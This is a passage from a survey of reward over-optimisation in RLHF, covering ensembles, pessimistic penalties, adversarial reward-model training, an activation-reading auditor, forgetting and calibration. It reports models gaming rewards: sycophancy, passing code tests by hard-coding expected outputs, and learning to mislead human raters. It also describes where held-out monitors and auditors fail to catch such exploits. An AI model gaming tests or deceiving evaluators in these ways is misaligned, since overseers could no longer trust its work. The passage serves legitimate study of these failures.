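The two weights are on different scales, so it is fairer to compare the best average quality each penalty allows, which is 0.88 with chi-squared and 0.83 with KL. However, pessimism doesn't remove the exploit, which takes over completely when the weight is below 0.005.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues built a combination of the two penalties into DPO by changing one line of the method. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the chi-squared penalty to responses sampled from a fixed model. They first bounded how far best-of-n can fall short of a good policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

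$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where $C$ measures how rarely the reference model writes the responses that the good policy would choose. The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. For some reward models, the loss really does grow like the second term. Their alternative draws many responses and then picks one at random with the chi-squared weights, and they proved that its guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

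In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a small Microsoft model called Phi-3-Mini answered school maths problems, and a weak reward model chose among 8,192 answers. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, the two methods gave gains of about 13% and 12%, so pessimism made no real difference. Across three sets of problems and four reward models, the pessimistic method scored higher in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues had also tuned the penalty weight for their own method, while they ran best-of-n at a fixed and very large $n$. The pessimistic method seems to protect well against a bad reward model but to offer little other benefit.

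*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training the reward model itself to be pessimistic, so that the policy can maximise it without a penalty.

### Asking people again

Restricting the policy leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can instead correct these errors as the policy changes, by collecting comparisons of its latest responses and retraining the reward model on them. The new comparisons label responses that the old reward model was never trained on. The budget rule from Aouad and colleagues, under which ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more nats, assumes that developers choose comparisons blindly, whereas here they choose them from the policy's latest responses.

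Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. Suppose that developers replace the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals, so that the policy covers a distance of $d/k$ against each one, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. If the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta\,d\log k$$

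Fresh comparisons add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward, where $d$ is the distance and $k$ is the number of reward models. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single reward model gives a peak gold reward of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. Using four reward models over the same distance would add 1.88.

This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic. It assumes that every round has as much left to gain as the first, so four rounds that each ran to their peak would yield four times the improvement of one. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short enough, but they did not test this. Fresh labels are also expensive, which is why much research looks for ways to do without them.

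### Several reward models at once

An ensemble is a cheaper way to find where the training data don't determine a reward model's score. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The models' scores should be similar where the data do determine them, but may differ elsewhere.

Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models give one response a score of 2, while three give a second response 5 and two give it −1. The second response wins on the mean, 2.6 against 2. It loses on the lowest score, −1 against 2, and on the mean minus half the variance, −1.7 against 2. A policy can still exploit the mean if one of the models badly overrates a response.

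Their setup resembled that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human labellers disagree about that often. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but using the ensemble's mean score did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce quality. A single reward model had needed a weight 20 times as large.

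Those results came from simulated labels. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data for two of its three tasks, and its results were less encouraging. To see how much the members of an ensemble needed to differ, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n beat the starting model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had been pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries.

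Even the most varied ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, about half its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they copied from the source. A model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All the reward models in each ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so the ensembles did not catch them.

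The researchers' explanation is that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls but wrongly agree on text unlike anything in the data, because they all extrapolate the same pattern. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that adding reward models removes their independent errors, but the policy converges on whatever bias they share.

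Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that policies trained with a single network with three output layers got similar gold rewards to policies trained with three separate reward models. Sharing a network reduces the compute an ensemble needs, but it presumably does little to make the ensemble's members more different from one another.

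### Training on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker that fooled leading reward models at least 79% of the time, and also used such attacks as training data. They paired each attack with an above-average response from the reference model and labelled the attack as the worse of the two. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find a successful attack.

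Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the version with a simulated gold reward, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a wider margin for error, which is useful when nobody knows exactly where the peak is. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more attacks made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

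The attacker relies on disagreement between two reward models, so the method misses anything that both overrate. An ensemble has the same weakness. In the experiment, greater disagreement between the two models went with lower quality among attacks (a correlation of −0.70), but was almost unrelated to quality among ordinary responses (−0.05). A penalty on disagreement may therefore mostly add noise until the policy has already over-optimised to some extent, which is a reason not to rely on disagreement alone.

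*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) supports the approach. Llama policies trained against reward models hardened with several kinds of attack drifted less from the reference model, and a language model judge preferred them. Hardening beyond a medium level brought no significant further gain.

### An auditor inside the reward model

The largest improvements among the 2026 methods come from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They also train an attacker, but use it to teach a small second network, the auditor, to recognise exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's activations, the numbers in the layer just before the score. It learns from responses that people preferred and from attacks that outscored a preferred response while differing from it in an unusual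 direction. The attacker meanwhile learns to evade the auditor.

During RLHF, the training program multiplies each reward by a power of the auditor's confidence that the response is genuine. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward, while exploits kept 5–7%.

Beigi and colleagues compared the method with earlier remedies on the same models. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible unit tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

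| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adversarial training | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

The earlier remedies all reduced the exploits but made the model less helpful than plain PPO did. With the auditor, sycophancy fell almost to its original level and the model lost hardly any helpfulness. But the model still gamed the tests in nearly a fifth of its programs, about five times as many as before training.

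The comparison may favour the auditor. Its inventors ran the comparison and had an incentive to tune their own method well, and the ensemble they tested averaged its models' scores, the least cautious of Coste and colleagues' three options. But part of the advantage seems to come from the auditor itself, because when Beigi and colleagues used the same attacks to retrain the reward model instead, sycophancy fell only to 43.1% and gaming to 32.3%.

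Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model's structure. They built each score from a small number of features that can only add to it, and gave the features and their weights probability distributions instead of fixed values. Because few features can be active at once, the reward model is less able to reward incidental cues such as length. They report substantially less over-optimisation than with standard reward models.

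### Noticing that it has happened

None of these methods is reliable enough for developers to train without checking the result. The easiest check is a held-out reward model, which scores the policy's responses but is not used in training. If the training score keeps rising after the held-out score stops rising, the policy is probably exploiting flaws in the training reward model. Bai and colleagues ran this check in 2022 by splitting their comparison data between two reward models, one for training the policy and one for scoring it.

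Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both reward models in that design started from language models pretrained on the same data, which makes them more alike than they should be. In their own tests, reward models that shared their pretraining with the one used for selection overrated the responses it scored highest, and this persisted as the models got larger. They also found that a judge trained on the same preference data detected less over-optimisation in the same policies than PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those data. A held-out judge should therefore differ from the reward model it checks in both pretraining and labels, though it will still miss any error the two share.

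Fresh human ratings avoid errors that only machines make, but they are slow and expensive, and Bukharin and colleagues note that small misalignments can easily go undetected. Measuring how often people prefer the new policy to the old one, to within two percentage points, takes about 2,400 comparisons, so a slow decline could continue for some time before anyone could be sure of it.

Rare exploits are even harder to catch. If a policy writes a terrible response 1% of the time, as in the second row of the heavy-tailed example, someone who reads 100 responses has a 37% chance of seeing no terrible ones. Raters also can't report faults they don't recognise.

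The auditor, which reads the reward model's activations, may offer a way to look for exploits directly. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. Those scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so they were useless for telling the two groups apart. GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. The activations evidently contained information about exploits that the reward model's final score left out.

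Auditors trained on one kind of exploit don't detect other kinds well. Beigi and colleagues measured how often an auditor would rank a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 50% is chance. When auditors trained on sycophancy were tested on excessive length, or the reverse, the figure was about 75%. Between either of these and code gaming, it was only 55–62%. An auditor therefore works best on faults that somebody already knew to look for. It also needs access to the internals of a fixed reward model, and once its verdicts affect the reward, the policy is training against the auditor too. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to hold up because it has already faced an attacker trying to evade it.

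### Errors that the labellers share

None of the methods described so far corrects a mistake that labellers make consistently. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, because people judged the grasp by what they could see.

Such an error can lie in the middle of the data, where labels are plentiful and all the reward models agree. Pessimism then has no uncertainty to penalise, and an attacker that searches for disagreement finds none. The auditor treats the responses that people preferred as examples of genuine quality, although Beigi and colleagues did check those responses against other measures. They accept that flaws in the preference data may need a different remedy. More comparisons from the same people would make the reward model more confident in the mistake. To find it, someone has to check the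 behaviour directly, for example by looking at the hand from another angle.

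## Does over-optimisation make a model less capable?

When the defences fail and a policy passes its peak, its responses get worse by the gold measure. That doesn't settle whether the model can do less than before. A model that apologises in reply to every question may still know the answers, and one that writes excellent answers may have become worse at tasks nobody tested during training. People often run together four kinds of loss:

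| What the model may lose | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Quality on the trained task | The gold reward on new prompts of the same kind |
| Skill on other tasks | Scores, before and after, on benchmarks that the training did not target |
| Variety | How much repeated responses to a prompt differ, or how many problems the model solves at least once in many attempts |
| Calibration | How closely its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right |

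Only falling quality on the trained task is part of the definition of over-optimisation. The other losses can happen without over-optimisation, and most of the evidence about them comes from models that nobody has shown to be over-optimised.

### Benchmarks before and after RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF made OpenAI's InstructGPT models worse than GPT-3, the model they were built from, on several public language benchmarks. Researchers call this kind of loss an "alignment tax". Labellers still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

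The remedy was to mix the reinforcement learning updates with updates that made ordinary pretraining text more probable. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but still lagged on two reading-comprehension benchmarks and on translation. Labellers liked the model about as much as before. Mixing in pretraining data also worked better than a heavier KL penalty, probably because the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training and so does not discourage the policy from changing how it handles other text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) combines the two ideas by computing a KL penalty on pretraining data, which prevented forgetting better than simply training on that data again.

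In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that RLHF improved their models on almost all the language benchmarks they tried and was compatible with training for specialised skills such as Python programming. In part of that work, they updated the reward model and policy every week with fresh human feedback, which should have limited over-optimisation.

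Neither result is strong evidence about over-optimised models. Labellers rated InstructGPT far above GPT-3, so the points it lost on benchmarks were an effect of ordinary training. Bai and colleagues did train some policies until their scores from a held-out reward model stopped improving, but they report the benchmark gains for their RLHF training in general. The summarisation policy that wrote "pls halp" was certainly over-optimised, but labellers judged only its summaries.

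A more useful test would vary the strength of optimisation and track how benchmark scores change. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) comes close. It added a small component trained on a reward signal and raised the component's weight from 0 to 2. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, and from 71.4 to 69.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It rose from 56.4 to 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B gained even more on TruthfulQA and lost only about 2 points on GSM8K, so the same treatment can lower one model's maths score much more than another's. These scores don't show whether performance on the trained task had peaked before the weight reached 2.

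How much capability a model loses also depends on the reward. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tested PPO-trained policies on a large collection of other language tasks and reported a "severe alignment tax" compared with the supervised model. Rewarding relevance and using different rewards for different kinds of request both reduced this loss.

Lambert and Calandra (2023) explain in *The Alignment Ceiling* that such losses can go unnoticed because developers commonly assume a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Training does not tie the reward to scores on other tasks.

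### Does forgetting follow KL divergence?

If a policy's scores on other tasks depend on how far it has moved, KL divergence should at least limit the damage. There is a simple bound. Suppose a benchmark gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The average score can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance, so for a given prompt

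$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $f$ is the score. *TMS* (2026) proves a version with a constant twice as large, and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar bound for tasks that a model learned earlier.

A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a drop of at most 10 percentage points in benchmark score. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so it rules out no drop at all. A response's divergence is the sum over its tokens, so an average of 0.001 nats per token in a 500-token answer allows a 50-point drop. The bound also requires the divergence on the benchmark's prompts, but developers usually measure it on the training prompts.

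Divergence on the training task sometimes predicts forgetting on other tasks surprisingly well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. Some learned by imitating example answers and others by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of programming problems. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with imitation, most sharply in the maths experiments.

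Across both methods, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. In a toy version with handwritten digits, where the researchers could train to convergence, it explained 96%. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the usual RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's responses, so it becomes large when the new policy stops producing responses the original model gave. The usual direction explained nearly as much in the toy version (93%), and the size of the change in the network's weights explained much less (34–58%).

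Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions to find out why the model forgot less with reinforcement learning. The methods differed in whether the model learned from its own responses and whether it learned from wrong answers. Learning from its own responses kept the model close to its starting point, while learning from wrong answers made little difference. In the toy version, they could also calculate which correct labels lay closest to the original model. Training the model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

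A short calculation shows how little a policy needs to move when the reward is simply right or wrong. Suppose that the original model answers correctly with probability $p$. The closest policy that is always correct drops the wrong answers and makes each correct one $1/p$ times as probable, so its KL divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

For a model that was right a quarter of the time, the closest policy that is always right is 1.4 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers converges to the closest perfect policy that the network can represent, where there is no more reward to gain. A learned reward usually has no such stopping point, since there may always be another response with a slightly higher score. The over-optimised summariser had moved about 250 nats, and the reassuring result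 about reinforcement learning may not apply to such a run.

Other evidence on KL divergence is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models for safety, fine-tuned them on school maths, and found that both safety and helpfulness rewards fell as the divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. These correlations are weak evidence because each covers only six training methods. KL divergence is probably a useful warning sign of forgetting but a poor measure of it.

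Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, can seriously damage its abilities. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. On one test that combined maths problems with instructions about format, correct answers rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the format instructions. RLHF normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, so people who compare a finished chatbot with the original pretrained model can blame reinforcement learning for losses that happened earlier.

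### Better on average, with fewer ways to succeed

A model can lose variety while its average score improves. Suppose it solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Given 64 attempts, it solves each problem at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9%. After training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 10% to 50%, but its success rate over 64 attempts has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

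In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in maths and programming. They trained models using automatic checks of the answers, on a fixed set of problems and without a KL penalty. For each test problem, they measured how far the model's success rate at the end of training fell below its best rate at any point in training. They called the average shortfall "unrecovered loss".

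They also tested replay, a remedy that saves the model's earlier successes and keeps training the model on them. The table shows three of their eight settings, with success rates in percent and the loss in percentage points.

| Model and task | Training | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in 64 | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, maths | Standard | 34.4 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
| | With replay | 41.3 | 75.5 | 4.5 |
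| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | Standard | 60.5 | 69.8 | 9.1 |
| | With replay | 59.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter-for-digit puzzles | Standard | 31.8 | 31.8 | 0.2 |
| | With replay | 58.6 | 59.4 | 1.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained 28.2 points on individual maths problems but then lost 17.5 of them, for a net improvement of 10.7 points. On the puzzles, standard training produced a model that did no better with 64 attempts than with one. Its unrecovered loss was tiny only because it had stopped learning early and had gained little that it could lose.

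The cause is that the policy learns only from its own current responses, which change as it trains. In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues collected the successful responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for ordinary supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. In five of six settings, the model trained in the original order solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each, even though the examples were the same. One Qwen model solved 51.9% of maths problems after training in the original order and 59.4% after training in shuffled order.

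This kind of loss can also become permanent within a run. If the policy no longer produces any correct answer to a problem, every attempt gets zero reward and there is nothing to reinforce. A KL penalty helped only partly. It pulls the policy towards the reference model, so it doesn't protect skills the policy learned later, and it did not reliably prevent training from collapsing at high learning rates.

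These rewards came from programmed checks, so there was no reward model to exploit. Training against a learned reward also narrows the output. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this to the exponential in the formula for the optimal policy, and Lambert and Calandra cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues as evidence that RLHF reduces the diversity of outputs. This narrowing can occur without a fall in the gold reward. It happens to some degree even in successful training, and the stories that all ended at a wedding are an extreme case.

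### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

ECE stands for expected calibration error, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The confidence may be the probability the model gives to its answer or a figure it states in words.

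Pretraining encourages calibration, because its loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Maximising a reward doesn't provide this incentive. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, matching how often each is right. If the reward model scores A one point above B, then with a penalty weight of 0.5 the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^2$, and the probability of A rises to 95%. Accuracy improves from 58% to 68%, since the model now gives the likelier answer more often. But it assigns 95% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time, even though the reward model has made no mistake.

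OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the best-known example of a model losing calibration in post-training. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and post-training weakened the match. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, warns that models may lose their calibration in RLHF because their answers become skewed towards the likelier ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each from a different stage of training. The pretrained and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained with DPO was significantly worse.

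Newer models don't always lose calibration in post-training. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found the post-trained version better calibrated at every size. Qwen3's post-training involved much more than RLHF, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a learned reward.

The loss of calibration also seems fairly easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0% by using a small pretrained model to guide corrections to its confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposes further fine-tuning to restore calibration.

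A model can also sound less certain than it should. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying there was no single answer, even when there clearly was one. They suspected this came partly from their instructions, which told labellers to reward humility.

### When the reward pays for format

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues compared reward-trained models directly with their supervised starting points. They trained Qwen models of 2 to 32 billion parameters that take both images and text. In one experiment, the model answered questions about charts, and the reward depended only on the format of its response. The reward rose 4.7-fold and accuracy 1.1-fold. Per unit of reward gained, accuracy improved about a quarter as much as it did with rewards that also checked the answer.

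Accuracy did not fall, so most of this training was wasted but did not destroy the model's ability to answer. However, the responses as a whole became worse than the supervised model's, as judged by a much larger model.

In the main experiments, the model could answer or refuse harmless and risky questions about images. An "outcome-only" reward depended on whether the model refused, not on what its answer said. Refusing a risky request scored 3 points and answering it scored −3, while answering a harmless one scored 1.5 and refusing it scored −1.5. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a request being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when $6p > 3(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above one third. A second reward also compared the response with a reference answer.

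The judge marked each response as hacked or not and scored it from 0 to 10 against the supervised model's response.

| Model size | Hacked, outcome-only reward | Hacked, reward with reference answers | Average change in quality, reward with reference answers | Responses that got worse, same reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
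| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

With the outcome-only reward, average quality fell by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest, and 54.9% of the largest model's responses were worse than before. The better reward raised average quality at every model size, but more than a quarter of responses still got worse.

Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning created new failures. Their evidence is that hacked responses were even more common among those the reward scored above the supervised model's response. That measure doesn't show whether the supervised model had already failed on the same question, so the direct comparison of quality is more convincing. The rewards were also hand-written formulas that involved no human preferences. Much of the damage was refusal of harmless requests, and a model can refuse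 these without having lost any ability to understand the image.

### Is the ability gone or only unused?

Over-optimisation with best-of-n does not make the language model less capable, because best-of-n never changes the model's weights. However bad the selected responses become, developers only need to stop selecting by the faulty score to reverse the decline.

In principle, something similar is true of the best policy under a KL penalty. Its formula can be run backwards:

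$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^*(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In theory, dividing out the effect of the reward gives back the reference model exactly. But real training changes weights that many skills share, so it can damage abilities unrelated to the reward.

Much of the apparent loss of ability in chatbots is probably a change in default behaviour. Lambert and Calandra mention a version of ChatGPT for which OpenAI acknowledged "cases of laziness". *CapTrack* (2026), which measured forgetting after training on legal and medical material, separates what a model can do from what it does by default. Competence fell moderately on average, while default behaviour, such as how readily a model refuses and how fully it answers, was among the things that changed most. Supervised instruction training did the most damage, and DPO applied afterwards reversed part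 of it, especially in default behaviour.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether abilities survive. The researchers trained a small model on English and French text, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. When the researchers reintroduced French before then, the model recovered it immediately. Later, its ability to relearn French dropped significantly. Models trained on an artificial grammar behaved the same way, and understood rules for far longer than they kept using them.

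Luo and colleagues propose that a steady push from the training data changes behaviour, while random noise in the updates slowly erodes the underlying ability. With learning rate $\eta$, the push moves the weights a distance proportional to $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, and the noise moves them a distance proportional to $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance therefore grows like $1/\eta$ for the push and $1/\eta^2$ for the noise. At a tenth of the learning rate, behaviour takes ten times as many steps to change and the ability takes a hundred times as many to erode. Their experiments at three learning rates fitted this prediction well. Pulling the weights back towards their original values could preserve the ability altogether.

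*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that models that seemed to have lost their skill at mathematics regained it after training on answer format alone. Shen and colleagues also used replay to recover solutions that a policy had stopped producing, but their method trained the policy on saved correct answers.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning or programmed checks. Nobody appears to have tried to recover the abilities of a policy heavily over-optimised against a learned reward, through either prompting or brief retraining. The experiment would need fairly few resources. Researchers could save versions of a policy before its output quality peaked, after the peak, and once its output had become incoherent. They could then fine-tune each version on a few hundred good responses and test it on unrelated benchmarks. If the incoherent version recovered as quickly as the earliest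 one, over-optimisation had mostly hidden its abilities.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome would depend on the learning rate and the length of the run. Reinforcement learning often uses low rates. Shen and colleagues, for example, tried values between 0.6 and 6 millionths, while the grammar experiments mostly used 100 millionths. If the same rule held, abilities could survive long after a policy had stopped showing them. Incoherent output would then be weak evidence that a model had lost them, and anyone relying on lost capability as a safeguard would need to test for it.

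## When is the exploiting output convincing instead of broken?

A policy that writes gibberish is easy to catch, but Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained one that wrote coherent text. They were training GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone when a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text labellers would have liked least. The researchers had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy quickly learned to write only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a run, as Toyota workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

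Reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. It didn't here because the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't spell out the arithmetic, but one reading fits what happened. Training maximises a single figure, the reward minus the penalty. Reversing that whole figure turns the penalty into a bonus for moving away from the reference model, which leads to gibberish. Reversing the penalty's own sign as well cancels the first reversal, and leaves

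$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training then pushes the policy towards the lowest-scoring text that is still close to normal language. The penalty depends only on how probable a response is under the reference model, so it preserves fluency whatever the reward favours. Without it, even a reward for something pleasant can ruin the prose. In the same paper, a policy trained to maximise positive sentiment without a penalty wrote "These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

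The reward model was right about what people disliked, so the explicit stories weren't an exploit, but they show how bad a policy's output can get while staying readable. With a KL penalty, an error in the reward may well produce fluent text that is wrong in some other way.

### The summariser that learned to copy

The same researchers' summariser failed less dramatically. It learned from 60,000 comparisons and copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these copied sentences to human-written summaries.

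Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and judged 26 and 29 of the copying policy's summaries accurate, compared with only 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, which paraphrased badly and often swapped names. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and hadn't mentioned copying, so copying was an easy way to meet their criteria. The policy also copied selectively, reproducing the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts overall but of only 0.2% of those that began with a greeting or a filler word such as "okay".

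But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. A program that just returned the first three sentences of the source beat the human-written summaries in 97% and 89% of comparisons. The trained policy beat them in 96% and 84%, and the program beat the policy in 55% and 60%. Labels went straight into a running training job, which made quality control difficult, so the researchers failed to catch labellers who were only checking for copying.

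The policy exploited the labellers, since even a reward model that imitated their judgements perfectly would have given copied sentences a high score. The team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, on data that included comparisons of the policy's latest summaries, but this didn't help because the labellers kept approving the copies.

### Errors of the reward model and errors of the labellers

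Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three rewards that a response can earn. Write $R^{*}$ for what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer, $R^{\text{human}}$ for the rating that a person with limited time would give, and $R^{\text{train}}$ for the score used in training. The total error in the training score then has two parts:

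$$R^{\text{train}} - R^{*} = \underbrace{\big(R^{\text{train}} - R^{\text{human}}\big)}_{\text{reward model's own error}} + \underbrace{\big(R^{\text{human}} - R^{*}\big)}_{\text{labellers' error}}$$

A person reading the output judges it by something close to $R^{\text{human}}$. If only the reward model is wrong, as when it scored scrambled code fragments above GPT-5's answers, the reader sees at once that the output is bad. If the labellers were wrong, the reader will probably make the same mistake and approve the output.

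The division is imperfect. A reward model can overrate length by more than its labellers did, and nobody will spot that in a single answer. What counts as a labeller's error also depends on the labeller's time and knowledge, so an expert with an hour may catch what a contractor with three minutes missed.

Wen and colleagues argue that fooling only the reward model is less harmful than fooling people, because people can reject the output, and easier, because the policy trains directly on the reward model's scores. To fool people as well, the policy has to find output that convinces readers whose ratings it never trained on. Wang and colleagues nevertheless think that reward hacking in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse" and more often produces output that looks good to whoever evaluates it.

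### More convincing, but no more correct

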